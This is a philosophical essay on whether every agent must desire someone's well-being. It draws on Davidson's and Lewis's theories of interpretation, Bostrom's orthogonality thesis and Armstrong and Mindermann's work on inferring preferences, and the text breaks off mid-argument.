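# Which desires an agent must have: well-being, concern for others, and what this means for AI

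## The question, and the terms it is asked in

We ordinarily explain what people do by citing their beliefs and desires. For example, someone went to the kitchen because she wanted tea and thought there was some in the cupboard. Philosophers have long asked what makes such an explanation correct. Some, following the American philosopher Donald Davidson, have concluded that nothing could have beliefs and desires unless it wanted at least some of the things we can recognise as worth wanting. That leaves open which things these are. The desire for one's own life to go well is an obvious candidate, and the desire for other people's lives to go well is a more demanding one.

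In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, a woman named Pam risks her life to save a man named Jim from a burning office building. We will assume that Jim is a stranger to her. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a second case, an artificial intelligence whose only basic goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in its future.

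Suppose someone explains the rescue by saying that Pam wanted Jim to live. That is right only if Pam believed that he was inside and that she could get him out, and her wanting him to live was part of what sent her in. The fact that he lived isn't enough. If she would have walked past had nobody been watching, the better explanation may be that she wanted to avoid blame. Similarly, "It wants paperclips" is true of the machine only if its behaviour follows what it takes to be the way to more paperclips, so that it melts down scrap when the wire runs out and drops any method that turns out not to work. Bostrom also describes his machine as wanting nothing else for its own sake, neither its own good nor anybody else's. The question is whether that description could ever correctly explain what something does.

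### Agents, beliefs and desires

Writers on AI often use "agent" loosely. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on the goals of AI systems, applies the word to anything that interacts with its environment and that we find it useful to describe as pursuing goals, including companies, governments and image classifiers as well as people. The term "interpretable agent" is more specific and means a system whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing to it beliefs and desires that make sense of what it does.

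Interpretationism is the view that having beliefs and desires is a matter of being best interpreted as having them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that this view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires and does not require consciousness. Some philosophers think it counts too many things as having them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) borrows the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is sufficient for having it, and supplemented interpretationism, on which it is sufficient only if certain background conditions also hold. One reason to add such conditions is that some pure versions seem to imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires.

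A belief succeeds when it fits the world, and a desire succeeds when the world comes to fit it. If Pam believes that Jim is in the building and he has already left, her belief is mistaken. If she wants him out and he is still inside, her desire is not mistaken, just not yet satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperatives, but notes that philosophers disagree about what the comparison literally means.

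Philosophers also disagree about what a desire is. On the most widely held account, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Other accounts tie desire to pleasure, or to seeing the thing as good. On holistic theories, of which interpretationism is one form, no single feature defines desire, and a creature wants something if it shows enough of the usual signs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these signs can include fitting the platitudes that creatures tend to desire what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure rather than pain. On such a theory, whether a supposed desire is a desire depends partly on what it is for.

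The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) uses cases like this to distinguish two senses of "want". In the merely behavioural sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get. In the fuller sense, he must also find it genuinely attractive. We can easily suppose that the paperclip machine wants paperclips in the behavioural sense, but it is much harder to say whether they could appeal to it.

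### Final desires, and desires for someone's good

Some things we want only as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the usual picture. A woman wants an espresso, believes that the best place for one is on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. That new desire can combine with a further belief to produce another, until she reaches something she can simply do. The desires that this reasoning produces are instrumental. They cannot all be of that kind, or the chain would run in a circle or go back for ever, so there must also be final desires, desires for something for its own sake. (Philosophers also call these "ultimate" or "intrinsic".)

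An observer can easily mistake one kind of desire for the other. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article on AI, describes an imaginary alien who offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would make a great many, and from a distance our factories might look like those of Bostrom's machine. But we would want the paperclips for the money, whereas the machine would go on making them without being paid. A desire can also be of both kinds. A father may want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep.

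A well-being desire is a final desire that someone's life go well. It is self-regarding if it concerns the agent's own well-being and other-regarding if it concerns someone else's. If Pam went into the fire to feel like a hero, her desire to save Jim was instrumental to a self-regarding desire. If she wanted Jim to live for his own sake, her desire was other-regarding.

Whether a desire is other-regarding depends on how the agent represents the person concerned. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John sees a man with his hair on fire and wants to help him, without realising that he is looking into a mirror. His desire counts as other-regarding because, as far as he knows, it concerns someone else. It also matters for whose sake the agent has the desire. Barrett points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that a parent can want a child to win an award for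 the child's sake or for the parent's own, so two parents might hope for the same result even though only one of them has an other-regarding desire.

Many final desires are neither self-regarding nor other-regarding. Bishop Joseph Butler noticed in the eighteenth century that a vengeful person may want his enemy harmed without expecting to gain from it. People also want great works of art to survive, or want to do their duty. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral. He might provide for it in his will, so he can't want it for the fun of watching. The machine's desire for paperclips is another example. Calling the machine selfish would therefore be wrong, since by Bostrom's description it cares no more about itself than about us.

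Concern for others, in this sense, also differs from what biologists call altruism. Biologists say an organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness (roughly, how many descendants it will have) and raises another's, which a creature without a mind can do. A mother who wants her children to thrive for their own sake has an other-regarding desire, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, her help will not usually be altruistic in the biologist's sense, because it tends to increase her own fitness.

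### What it is for a life to go well

Well-being is what is good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Most philosophers sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she feels anything when she gets it. Objective list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

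The three theories sometimes disagree about which desires are well-being desires, though less often than one might expect. If someone wants a friend's agony to stop, all three will normally count that outcome as good for the friend. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of whether AI models consider benefit and harm to others for their own sake, distinguishes trying to improve another's experiences from trying to satisfy its preferences, but measures the two together because they are so hard to tell apart in practice.

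The desire theory makes it easy to confuse having a well-being with wanting it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports that some people take the satisfaction of desires to matter even for beings that are not conscious. If they are right, and if the paperclip machine has desires, then it has a well-being, and every new paperclip adds to it. But the machine can want paperclips without caring whether getting them is good for it. People can also want something for reasons other than their own good. In an example from Heathwood, you let a friend have the last slice of pizza while secretly craving it yourself, and you remain glad all evening that the friend got it. You did what you most wanted to do, and the act was surely still selfless.

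### Four claims, and what follows from what

With these terms in hand, the claims at issue are:

- The core-desires claim: every interpretable agent has enough core desires, that is, enough of the desires on some list of things recognisably worth wanting.
- The well-being requirement: every interpretable agent has at least one well-being desire.
- The self-regard requirement: every interpretable agent has at least one self-regarding desire.
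- The concern-for-others requirement: every interpretable agent has at least one other-regarding desire.

The self-regard requirement and the concern-for-others requirement each entail the well-being requirement, since wanting one's own good or a neighbour's is wanting someone's good. The well-being requirement entails neither of them. If some agents were thorough egoists and all the rest cared about others but not themselves, every agent would want someone's life to go well, but both narrower requirements would be false. An agent might even want the world to contain flourishing lives without minding whose they were. It would meet the well-being requirement, but it is hard to say whether it would meet either of the narrower ones.

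How the core-desires claim bears on the others depends on what "enough" means. On a holistic account, whether an agent is interpretable depends on its whole set of attitudes, so it needs enough core desires but no particular one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list has ten desires and that two of them are well-being desires. If six are enough, an agent can have six of the other eight and want nobody's well-being. If an agent needs nine, it must have at least one well-being desire, because there are only eight others. In general, with *n* desires on the list, *w* of them well-being desires, and *k* the number an agent needs, the well-being requirement follows only if *k* is greater than *n* − *w*. "Enough" may not be a matter of counting, but on any reading the step from the core-desires claim to the well-being requirement needs a further premise. The well-being requirement, in turn,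 would give all agents one kind of desire in common but would not settle whether they need any others on the list.

Even a weak desire can satisfy the concern-for-others requirement. A ruthless man who is faintly fond of his sister meets it if he wants her life to go well for her own sake, even if his other desires always outweigh this one. But the requirement applies to every possible agent, which makes it a stronger claim than either side needs in the old dispute about human selfishness. Psychological egoists hold that all of our final desires are self-regarding, and their opponents hold that some are other-regarding. Both claims are about actual human beings. Proof that people often care about strangers would refute egoism, but it would leave open whether an agent could care about nobody.

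### Three kinds of "must"

When a philosopher says that an agent *must* want someone's well-being, this may mean that the desire is constitutive of agency, so that nothing without it counts as an agent. Similarly, someone who pushes chess pieces around with no regard for the rules isn't playing chess, even badly. On this reading, a thing that wanted nobody's well-being would not be an agent, and it would be false to say that it wants paperclips, however many it produced.

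The "must" may instead express a demand of rationality, which an agent can fail to meet while remaining an agent. Bostrom quotes Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He therefore prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but we can still explain and predict what the man does from what he wants, and he may plan very skillfully to get it.

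Or the word may refer to a regularity among evolved creatures. Bostrom expects that an intelligent alien would have motives concerning food, injury and perhaps the protection of its young, and that one from a social species might be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims more broadly that evolved intelligence is inherently connected with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even if such a regularity held for every animal, it would not settle what a designed system might want.

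These differences matter for AI because of what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

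A demand of rationality is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, as he points out, because an agent can reason superbly about means while its ends are irrational. A regularity among evolved creatures does not contradict the thesis either, because it also covers agents that never evolved. A constitutive requirement would conflict with the thesis directly, but only in part. Even if every agent had to want someone's well-being, an agent could still want paperclips more than anything else, though it could not want only paperclips.

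## How an interpreter works out what an agent wants

If an agent's beliefs and desires are those that the best interpretation assigns to it, we need to know what makes one interpretation better than another. Philosophers approach this through a thought experiment called radical interpretation. An interpreter meets someone without knowing his language or anything about his mind, and she has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

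In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) calls this person Karl and gives the interpreter all the physical facts about him: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every part of his body is made of, and how all this would have gone in other circumstances. She starts with no facts about his mind. No real interpreter could know so much, but Lewis used her to ask how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes and wants, not to offer a practical method. He assumed that two Karls who were physically alike in every respect could not want different things.

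### Why beliefs and desires have to come together

Even a simple action can have several explanations. Suppose a stranger has lost his wedding ring on a beach, and Nora, a passer-by, will help him look for it if the search takes three hours but not if it takes five. Assume she minds losing each hour equally, so we can use hours to measure how much she wants other things. If she chooses rationally and cares only about her time and the stranger getting his ring back, she will search when *p* × *v* is greater than the number of hours the search takes. Here *p* is the probability she assigns to finding the ring, and *v* is the most hours she would give up to guarantee that he gets it back.

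We can infer from Nora's choices that *p* × *v* lies between 3 and 5, but not what *p* and *v* are. She may be hopeful, with *p* at 0.8 and *v* at 5, or doubtful, with *p* at 0.4, but want the stranger to have the ring twice as much, so that *v* is 10. Either way, searching is worth 4 to her. Or she may not care about the stranger at all, but want a reputation for kindness, which is also worth 4 to her and which she would get for searching whether or not she found anything.

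An interpreter can tell these readings apart by asking what Nora would do in other circumstances. The table shows how many hours searching would be worth to her.

| Reading | People are watching, and the ring may not turn up | Nobody will ever know that she helped | People are watching, and she is sure to get the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful (*p* = 0.8, *v* = 5) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Doubtful (*p* = 0.4, *v* = 10) | 4 | 4 | 10 |
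| Wants a reputation worth 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If Nora would still search for three hours when nobody could ever find out, she isn't doing it for her reputation. To learn whether she is hopeful or doubtful, we have to change the odds. Suppose she can see the ring at the bottom of a drain and is certain she can get it out, but it will take her seven hours. If she was hopeful before, she will leave it there, because the ring is worth only 5 to her, whereas if she was doubtful, she will stay. Halving her chances, as a rising tide might, wouldn't help us tell, because searching would then be worth 2 on both readings.

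These tests are less decisive than they look. If Nora won't search for three hours in secret, she may still care about the stranger a little. For example, if half of the original 4 came from each desire, she would search in secret for one hour. If she does search in secret, she may be trying to avoid feeling guilty. The test with the drain also depends on what she believes. If she is so pessimistic that she gives herself only an even chance of reaching a ring she can see, a *v* of 10 makes the attempt worth just 5, and she will walk away even though she very much wants him to have it. We would normally dismiss this possibility, but only because we assume people believe roughly what their evidence supports.

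Nora could tell us why she is searching, but that would help only if we understood her. What a speaker says depends on both what she believes and what her words mean, just as what she does depends on both what she believes and what she wants. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson therefore has his interpreter work out meanings and beliefs at the same time, and he models this method on decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice.

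### Lewis's constraints

Lewis lists six principles that an interpretation of Karl should satisfy as well as possible. Two of them directly concern what Karl wants. Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to spell this out in terms of probability and value, as we did for Nora. Under the Principle of Charity, we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want. We use our own opinion of what he ought to want because, as Lewis remarks, we can hardly go by an opinion we don't hold.

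To interpret Karl charitably, we should ascribe to him the mistakes we would have made if we had met with the same misleading evidence, rather than crudely assume that he agrees with us about everything. For desires, Lewis suggests that some set of basic values should produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. If Karl runs from a doctor whom we are eager to see, he may want to stay healthy as much as we do but think that the doctor is a poisoner. The match can only be rough because upbringing also affects what people value, such as whether Karl has learned to like raw eel.

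The other four principles mostly concern language. Karl should generally try to speak truthfully and expect the same of others (Truthfulness), and what he is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes (Manifestation). The rules that give his sentences their meanings should be finite and preferably simple (Generativity). He should also have the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours (Triangle). Lewis preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then work out what his words mean. An interpreter who follows this order could presumably complete the first step for a creature that has no language.

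Lewis took the principles from common sense. In his view, our ordinary understanding of people implicitly defines beliefs and desires, so nothing counts as Karl's beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to these principles. If charity is part of what defines desire, and not only a tip for guessing well, there is some limit to how unreasonable a creature's desires can be. A creature with thoroughly unreasonable desires would then be impossible, not just hard to understand. The limit is loose, though, because desires need only conform "more or less", and Lewis does not say how far they can depart from the principles.

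Sometimes no interpretation will satisfy every principle, and several compromises will be equally good. Lewis gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations of someone's beliefs and desires could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show that we had not yet found all the principles. Many philosophers are more willing to accept such ties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the thesis of indeterminacy from W. V. Quine to Davidson and explains it as the claim that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

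The philosopher Daniel Dennett puts more weight on prediction. In what he calls the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent. We ask what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs or purpose, and we expect it to act accordingly. This lets us predict that a chess computer will protect its queen, even if we know nothing about its circuits. According to Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts what it does. If two interpretations predict its behaviour equally well, he accepts that there might be no further fact about which is right.

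### Readings that no behaviour can separate

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis showed how easily such ties arise if an interpretation only has to fit what the agent does. In his simplified picture, an interpretation assigns a probability and a value to every possible world, or complete way things might be. Some worlds differ only in ways that don't affect the agent's evidence or behaviour. If we swap the probabilities and values of two such worlds, we get a new interpretation that fits the agent's behaviour exactly as well as the old one.

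Suppose Nora returns the ring and never hears of the stranger again. On a sensible interpretation, she gives a probability of 0.9 to his being happy afterwards, which she values at 10, and 0.1 to his being miserable, which she values at −10. The expected value of returning the ring is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10), or 8. A second interpretation swaps both the probabilities and the values, so that she is 90 per cent confident he will be miserable and wants him to be. The expected value is still 8, and she still returns the ring. Since she will never find out how he is, nothing she sees or does counts against this interpretation. Lewis admitted that his picture left out a great deal, but he conjectured that the same swap would work in a more realistic one.

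The problem gets worse if the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what people want from how they behave. This usually involves assuming that people choose rationally, apart from random errors, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide the explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *P*, which contains all of the person's skills and biases, turns *R* into behaviour. If π describes what the person would do in every situation, an explanation fits when *P*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help.

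Their first theorem is that, for any pattern of behaviour π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one such planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Nora's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything at all, since she could be someone whose desires make no difference to what she does.

That explanation looks contrived, and we might hope to exclude it by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Since we can recover Nora's behaviour from any explanation that fits, no such explanation can be much simpler than a bare description of her behaviour. But some absurd explanations are almost as simple as that:

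- Nora wants nothing, and behaves as she does regardless.
- Nora wants only to do, in each situation, the very thing that she does there, and she always does what she wants most.
- Nora wants only to avoid doing the things that she does, and she always does what she wants least.

They also show that any explanation that fits has an opposite that fits equally well. We get it by reversing the sign of every value in *R* and replacing *P* with a planner −*P* that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite. The two changes cancel out, because −*P*(−*R*) = *P*(*R*) = π. The new explanation is about as simple as the original, since we have only added a couple of minus signs.

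We can check this with the hopeful reading of Nora. Originally, searching for three hours had a net value of 0.8 × 5 − 3, or 1, which was better than the 0 for walking on. On the reversed reading, she wants the ring to stay lost, enjoys wasting her time, and always chooses the worst option by her own standards. Searching for three hours now has a net value of −1, which is worse than 0, so she searches. Searching for five hours would have a net value of −4 + 5, or 1, which is better than 0, so she walks on. Secrecy and better odds can't rule out this reading, because it predicts the same choices as the original in every situation. But a machine that accepted it and tried to give Nora what she wanted would hide the ring.

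The results about simplicity depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Nora was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are easy to express. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones, citing how much detail an accurate account of human biases would need and how much people disagree about what is rational. The reversal does not depend on this conjecture. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, which she cannot learn from behaviour alone. Since we often agree about what other people want, they infer that we must already share some of these assumptions.

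### Why it is tempting to constrain desires

Lewis's Rationalization Principle rules out the reversed Nora, whose desires give her no reason to do what she does, and the Nora who wants nothing. But a Nora who wants only to do whatever she does is perfectly rational, and so is a Nora who wants the stranger to be miserable where she will never see it. To rule them out, we need a further constraint on what agents want, or at least on what they believe.

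We also can't assume that people are perfectly rational. Otherwise we would have to say that a man who misses his train because he misread the clock and then dawdled over breakfast must have cared more about breakfast. But once we allow that people sometimes fail to do what would get them what they want, we need some idea of what they want that doesn't come just from what they do. We could get it from what is worth wanting, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't require this, because it leaves open which normative assumptions to make. An observer might do well enough by assuming that people are fairly competent and want what human beings usually want, whether or not those things are good.

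Lewis's 1983 remedy was to presume that agents have attitudes we would consider reasonable for someone who had lived their lives. For example, we should interpret someone as having a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire to live for an even number of weeks if she was born on a Monday and for a long time otherwise. If nothing she does favours either reading, we should attribute the ordinary desire to her. The presumption can be overridden. Lewis allows that someone could decide to follow a bizarre rule of arithmetic to tease philosophers, but they would have to say or think something that made the ordinary interpretation fit badly.

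The desire about Mondays is gerrymandered, meaning that its object combines unrelated things. A rule against gerrymandered desires won't exclude every strange desire, because some, such as a desire for a stranger's misery or for paperclips, aren't gerrymandered. But Lewis also thought there were limits on which basic desires an agent could have. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, quotes a later paper in which Lewis says that a "bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". Lewis calls these limits presumptive, however, and Elliott argues that they mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. If so, they give us a reason to say that Nora wants the stranger to be happy rather than miserable in secret. They give us much less reason to deny that a machine wants paperclips when no other interpretation fits what it does.

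In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2023) gives reasonableness a larger role. In his version of radical interpretation, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalises how she is disposed to act given her evidence. That is the interpretation on which she has the best reasons, including moral reasons, for what she believes and does. If nothing Nora would ever do could show whether she was helping for the stranger's sake or for her reputation, his view would presumably favour the interpretation that she was helping for the stranger's sake.

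Williams wants to explain how one person can want something more than another does. Adding the same amount to all of Nora's values, or doubling them all, would not change what she would choose. So if choices were our only guide, there would be no fact about whether she wanted something more than her neighbour did, or even about whether she was choosing the best of several delightful options or the least bad of several awful ones. Williams points out that desires can be unreasonable in how strong they are as well as in what they are for. Someone who slightly prefers granary bread to white would be unreasonable to care as much about that difference as about the one between a warm front room and death by torture. We can therefore prefer interpretations that keep an agent's desires in proportion.

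But Williams thinks this can still give the wrong answer. He imagines two people, Bob and Bob\*, who have lived almost identical lives and would make the same choices, although Bob hates nearly everything and Bob\* loves nearly everything. They seem to have the same reasons, so the most reasonable interpretation would ascribe the same desires to both. Williams therefore includes pleasure and displeasure among the facts the interpreter starts from. What someone wants then depends partly on how she feels, so an interpreter who knew only her choices and circumstances could be wrong about what she wants.

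Williams's simple model also uses reasonable desires to break ties. We first look for interpretations on which the agent is coherent and chooses sensible means to her ends, and among those we pick the one that gives her desires closest to those she ideally ought to have. He mentions an alternative that would sacrifice some coherence to get better desires. On that alternative, we might have to say that Bostrom's paperclip machine wants something worthwhile and pursues it incompetently. That seems a poor explanation of a machine that starts melting down scrap as soon as its wire runs out.

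### Desires as inner states

Other philosophers think that desires are inner states, which we have whether or not the best interpretation of our behaviour includes them. Elliott describes a common picture on which beliefs and desires are representations in a computational system, usually sentence-like ones. What a representation is about may depend, for example, on its causal connections with the environment or on its biological function. Whether it is a belief or a desire is a separate question about the system. On this view, a machine would want paperclips if it contained a representation of more paperclips that functioned as a desire, even if it wanted nothing else that we could recognise as worth wanting. A good interpretation would be evidence of what the machine wanted, as a diagnosis is evidence of what disease a patient has.

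This view lets us use more evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows only what people do. If we could look inside Nora, we might find her comparing different ways of getting the ring back, which would be good evidence against the suggestion that she wants nothing. It is less clear that this would refute the reversed reading, because the quantities in her brain aren't labelled as good or bad. Lewis's swapped interpretations also pose a difficulty, since he designed them to fit the causal roles of an agent's inner states as well as her behaviour. Anyone who wants to do without charity needs some other explanation of why Nora's state is a desire for the stranger's happiness and not for his undetected misery.

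Lewis's position combines parts of both views. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he concludes that he was wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He compares Karl to a defective calculator of a mass-produced model. In that model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. The state may not have its usual effects in the defective calculator, but we would still say that the calculator has that number in the register. Similarly, Karl might count as wanting fame because he is in the state that normally plays the role of wanting fame in human beings, even if we would never guess it from Karl alone.

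For this reason, Elliott denies that Lewis was an interpretationist in Davidson's sense. Lewis called himself a "robust realist" about beliefs and desires, and took them to be inner states that cause behaviour. He still gave charity a role. He thought we identify a state as a desire for fame by using our common-sense theory of people, which includes presumptions about what people reasonably want.

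If Lewis is right, we should be careful about drawing conclusions from unusual individuals. A man who never did anything for anyone might still want other people's lives to go well, if he was in the state that normally plays the role of that desire in human beings. Lewis insists that such cases must be exceptional, because a state that hardly ever led people to help others would not play that role. He also says that if Karl were unique, it would be right to interpret him on his own. Similarly, if there were only one paperclip machine, we would have no normal machines of its kind to compare it with, so we would have to decide what it wanted from how it worked and what it did, or would do in other circumstances.

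## The argument that agents must share a core of desires

Lewis used charity about desires mainly to choose between interpretations that fit an agent's behaviour equally well. Davidson gave it a much larger role. He argued that we could not make out what someone wants at all unless he wanted many of the things we want, and that the values people have to share in this way are largely correct. He developed the idea in *Expressing Evaluations* (1984) and several later essays. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, treats it as a transcendental argument, which starts from something we all accept and asks what else must be true for it to be possible. In outline:

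1. Some agents have beliefs and desires about definite things.
2. An agent has such beliefs and desires only if an interpreter could work out what they are.
3. An interpreter can do this for beliefs only by taking the agent to be mostly consistent, and by assuming that the things around him cause him to believe roughly what they would cause her to believe.
4. The same is true of desires.
5. So every such agent shares many basic values with anyone who could interpret him.
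6. The values that people must share to understand each other also set the standards for who is right when they disagree.
7. So every such agent has a core of values that are, by and large, correct.

Lines 5 and 7 are conclusions, and the others are premises. Davidson often uses "value" and "desire" interchangeably, so line 7 looks very much like the core-desires claim. But someone might judge that a thing is valuable without wanting it, so the two claims could still differ.

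### How agreement makes understanding possible

Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson came to divide charity into two principles, coherence and correspondence. Under coherence, the interpreter should find the agent largely rational by her own standards. In Lillehammer's examples, Andy can't think that Harry is a bachelor unless he also thinks that Harry is an unmarried man, and if Sheila proposes to Harry, she must want to marry him or want something else she expects a proposal to bring about. People can be less than perfectly coherent, but the less coherent they are, the less definite it is what they think.

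Many bizarre sets of attitudes are perfectly coherent, including Nora's when she helps a stranger but secretly wants him to be miserable. Correspondence is supposed to rule these out by connecting attitudes to their causes. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of a man who says "Lo, a rabbit" when we can see that the animal is a hedgehog. If we have got on well until now by taking his word "rabbit" to mean rabbits, and he could not see the animal's head from where he stood, it is better to say that he made a mistake than to decide that his word also covers hedgehogs. We can identify this mistake only because we agree with him about so much else.

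Davidson thought we find out what people want in the same way. Suppose Karl moves his chair whenever the sun reaches his face. We would move too, to get away from the glare, so we assume he wants to be out of the sun. Moving also brings him closer to the wall, but we wouldn't care about that, so we don't assume he does.

Davidson asks only for enough agreement with Karl "to give point to our differences". Lillehammer distinguishes two ways people can want the same thing. Harry and Andy might each want pickled eels for himself, or they might both want Harry to have them. On Lillehammer's reading, Davidson needs some agreement of both kinds but can allow differences in taste. If Harry would rather have ice cream, he and Andy can agree that Harry should get the ice cream and Andy the eels.

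### Whether an interpreter must be able to find out

The second premise, that an agent's attitudes must be open to an interpreter, is controversial. Davidson's defence, as Ludwig reconstructs it, begins with the claim that language is public, so anyone who might interpret a speaker must be able to get the evidence for what his words mean. We can't work out what he thinks separately from what he means, so the evidence for his thoughts must be public too.

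An obvious objection is that a creature might have thoughts without having a language. Davidson denied this because he held that nobody can have beliefs without the idea that a belief may be mistaken, and that only creatures who communicate can have that idea. Ludwig answers that someone could arrive at that idea alone, for example by rechecking a calculation that had led to trouble and finding the error.

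The philosopher Claudine Verheggen replies on Davidson's behalf that a creature that had never communicated with anyone would have no thoughts about definite things, and so could not have made a definite mistake. If it watched television, its reactions would have many causes, including the light in front of the screen, the screen itself, the cable box and ultimately the Big Bang. Nothing would make its thoughts be about the screen rather than one of the other causes. Davidson hoped that adding a second viewer would help single out a cause the two share, but Verheggen notes that they share all of these causes. In her view, their thoughts are about the screen only if they can talk about it and each has the idea that the other might be wrong.

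Ludwig doubts that adding a second person solves the problem, because if absurd interpretations fit one viewer, we can probably construct equally absurd ones for two. He also thinks the defence is circular. Davidson uses the claim that thought needs language to show that something publicly available must fix what our thoughts are about. But his argument for that claim already assumes that something we can specify independently must fix what they are about.

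Lillehammer sets these doubts aside and grants Davidson his view of the mind to see what follows. Even then, the argument depends heavily on what evidence the interpreter may use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behavioural evidence, with Lewis's, who has all the physical facts. The paper adds a third, who starts from computational facts, such as a system's algorithm and internal states. Like someone who could look inside Nora, this interpreter might have less need to assume shared values.

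### Whether desires work like beliefs

Ludwig's main objection is to the step from beliefs to desires. Suppose a man accepts a sentence when and only when the moon is full. If we assume he is right about the moon, we can infer that the sentence means that the moon is full, and that he believes it. We can't infer his desires in the same way, because people often want things that are not there. He may most want a full moon on nights when there isn't one. To find out what he wants, we have to look for desires that would make his behaviour rational given his beliefs. This requires him to agree with us about his surroundings, but it doesn't seem to require him to want what we want.

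Davidson might answer that some desires respond reliably to what is around us. The glare causes Karl's wish to get out of it, and pain and the smell of food cause desires in much the same way. This is a fair point about simple reactions, but it would be much harder to say what in Karl's surroundings regularly causes a desire to end poverty, which is one of Davidson's own examples. If the argument works only for simple reactions, it supports only a small core of shared desires.

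Behaviour alone can't settle what Nora wants, so Davidson is right that interpreters need to assume something about desires. But they might assume only that people want what human beings usually want, and an interpreter who wanted none of those things could use that assumption as well as we could. Lillehammer reports that Lewis considered an account of mind and value like Davidson's and found it "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

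### Myers and Verheggen's version

In *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, Verheggen wrote the half about thought and language, and Robert Myers wrote the half about values. Myers tries to avoid the difficulty about desires by starting with normative beliefs, or beliefs about what counts in favour of doing something. As Ludwig presents it, the argument has two main premises. The first is that we must interpret people as having mostly true beliefs, including normative ones. The second is that people's desires, taken as a whole, typically depend on their normative beliefs. If both are true, people generally want things they really have reason to want.

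Humeans, named after David Hume, reject the second premise. They hold that our most basic desires are not governed by beliefs about what is worth wanting. On their view, to call something good is to express a desire for it, or to report what follows from our desires and the facts.

Myers argues against them with an example about chess. He wants to beat credible opponents and could improve his chances by unnerving them, but he isn't even slightly disposed to do so. He explains that he wants to win because he believes it is good to develop the skills that winning requires, and unnerving people would not require those skills.

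Ludwig replies that decision theory can explain this without any appeal to what is good. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *O*, of how likely each outcome is if one does *a*, multiplied by how much one wants it:

EV(*a*) = Σ *P*(*O* | *a*) × *V*(*O*)

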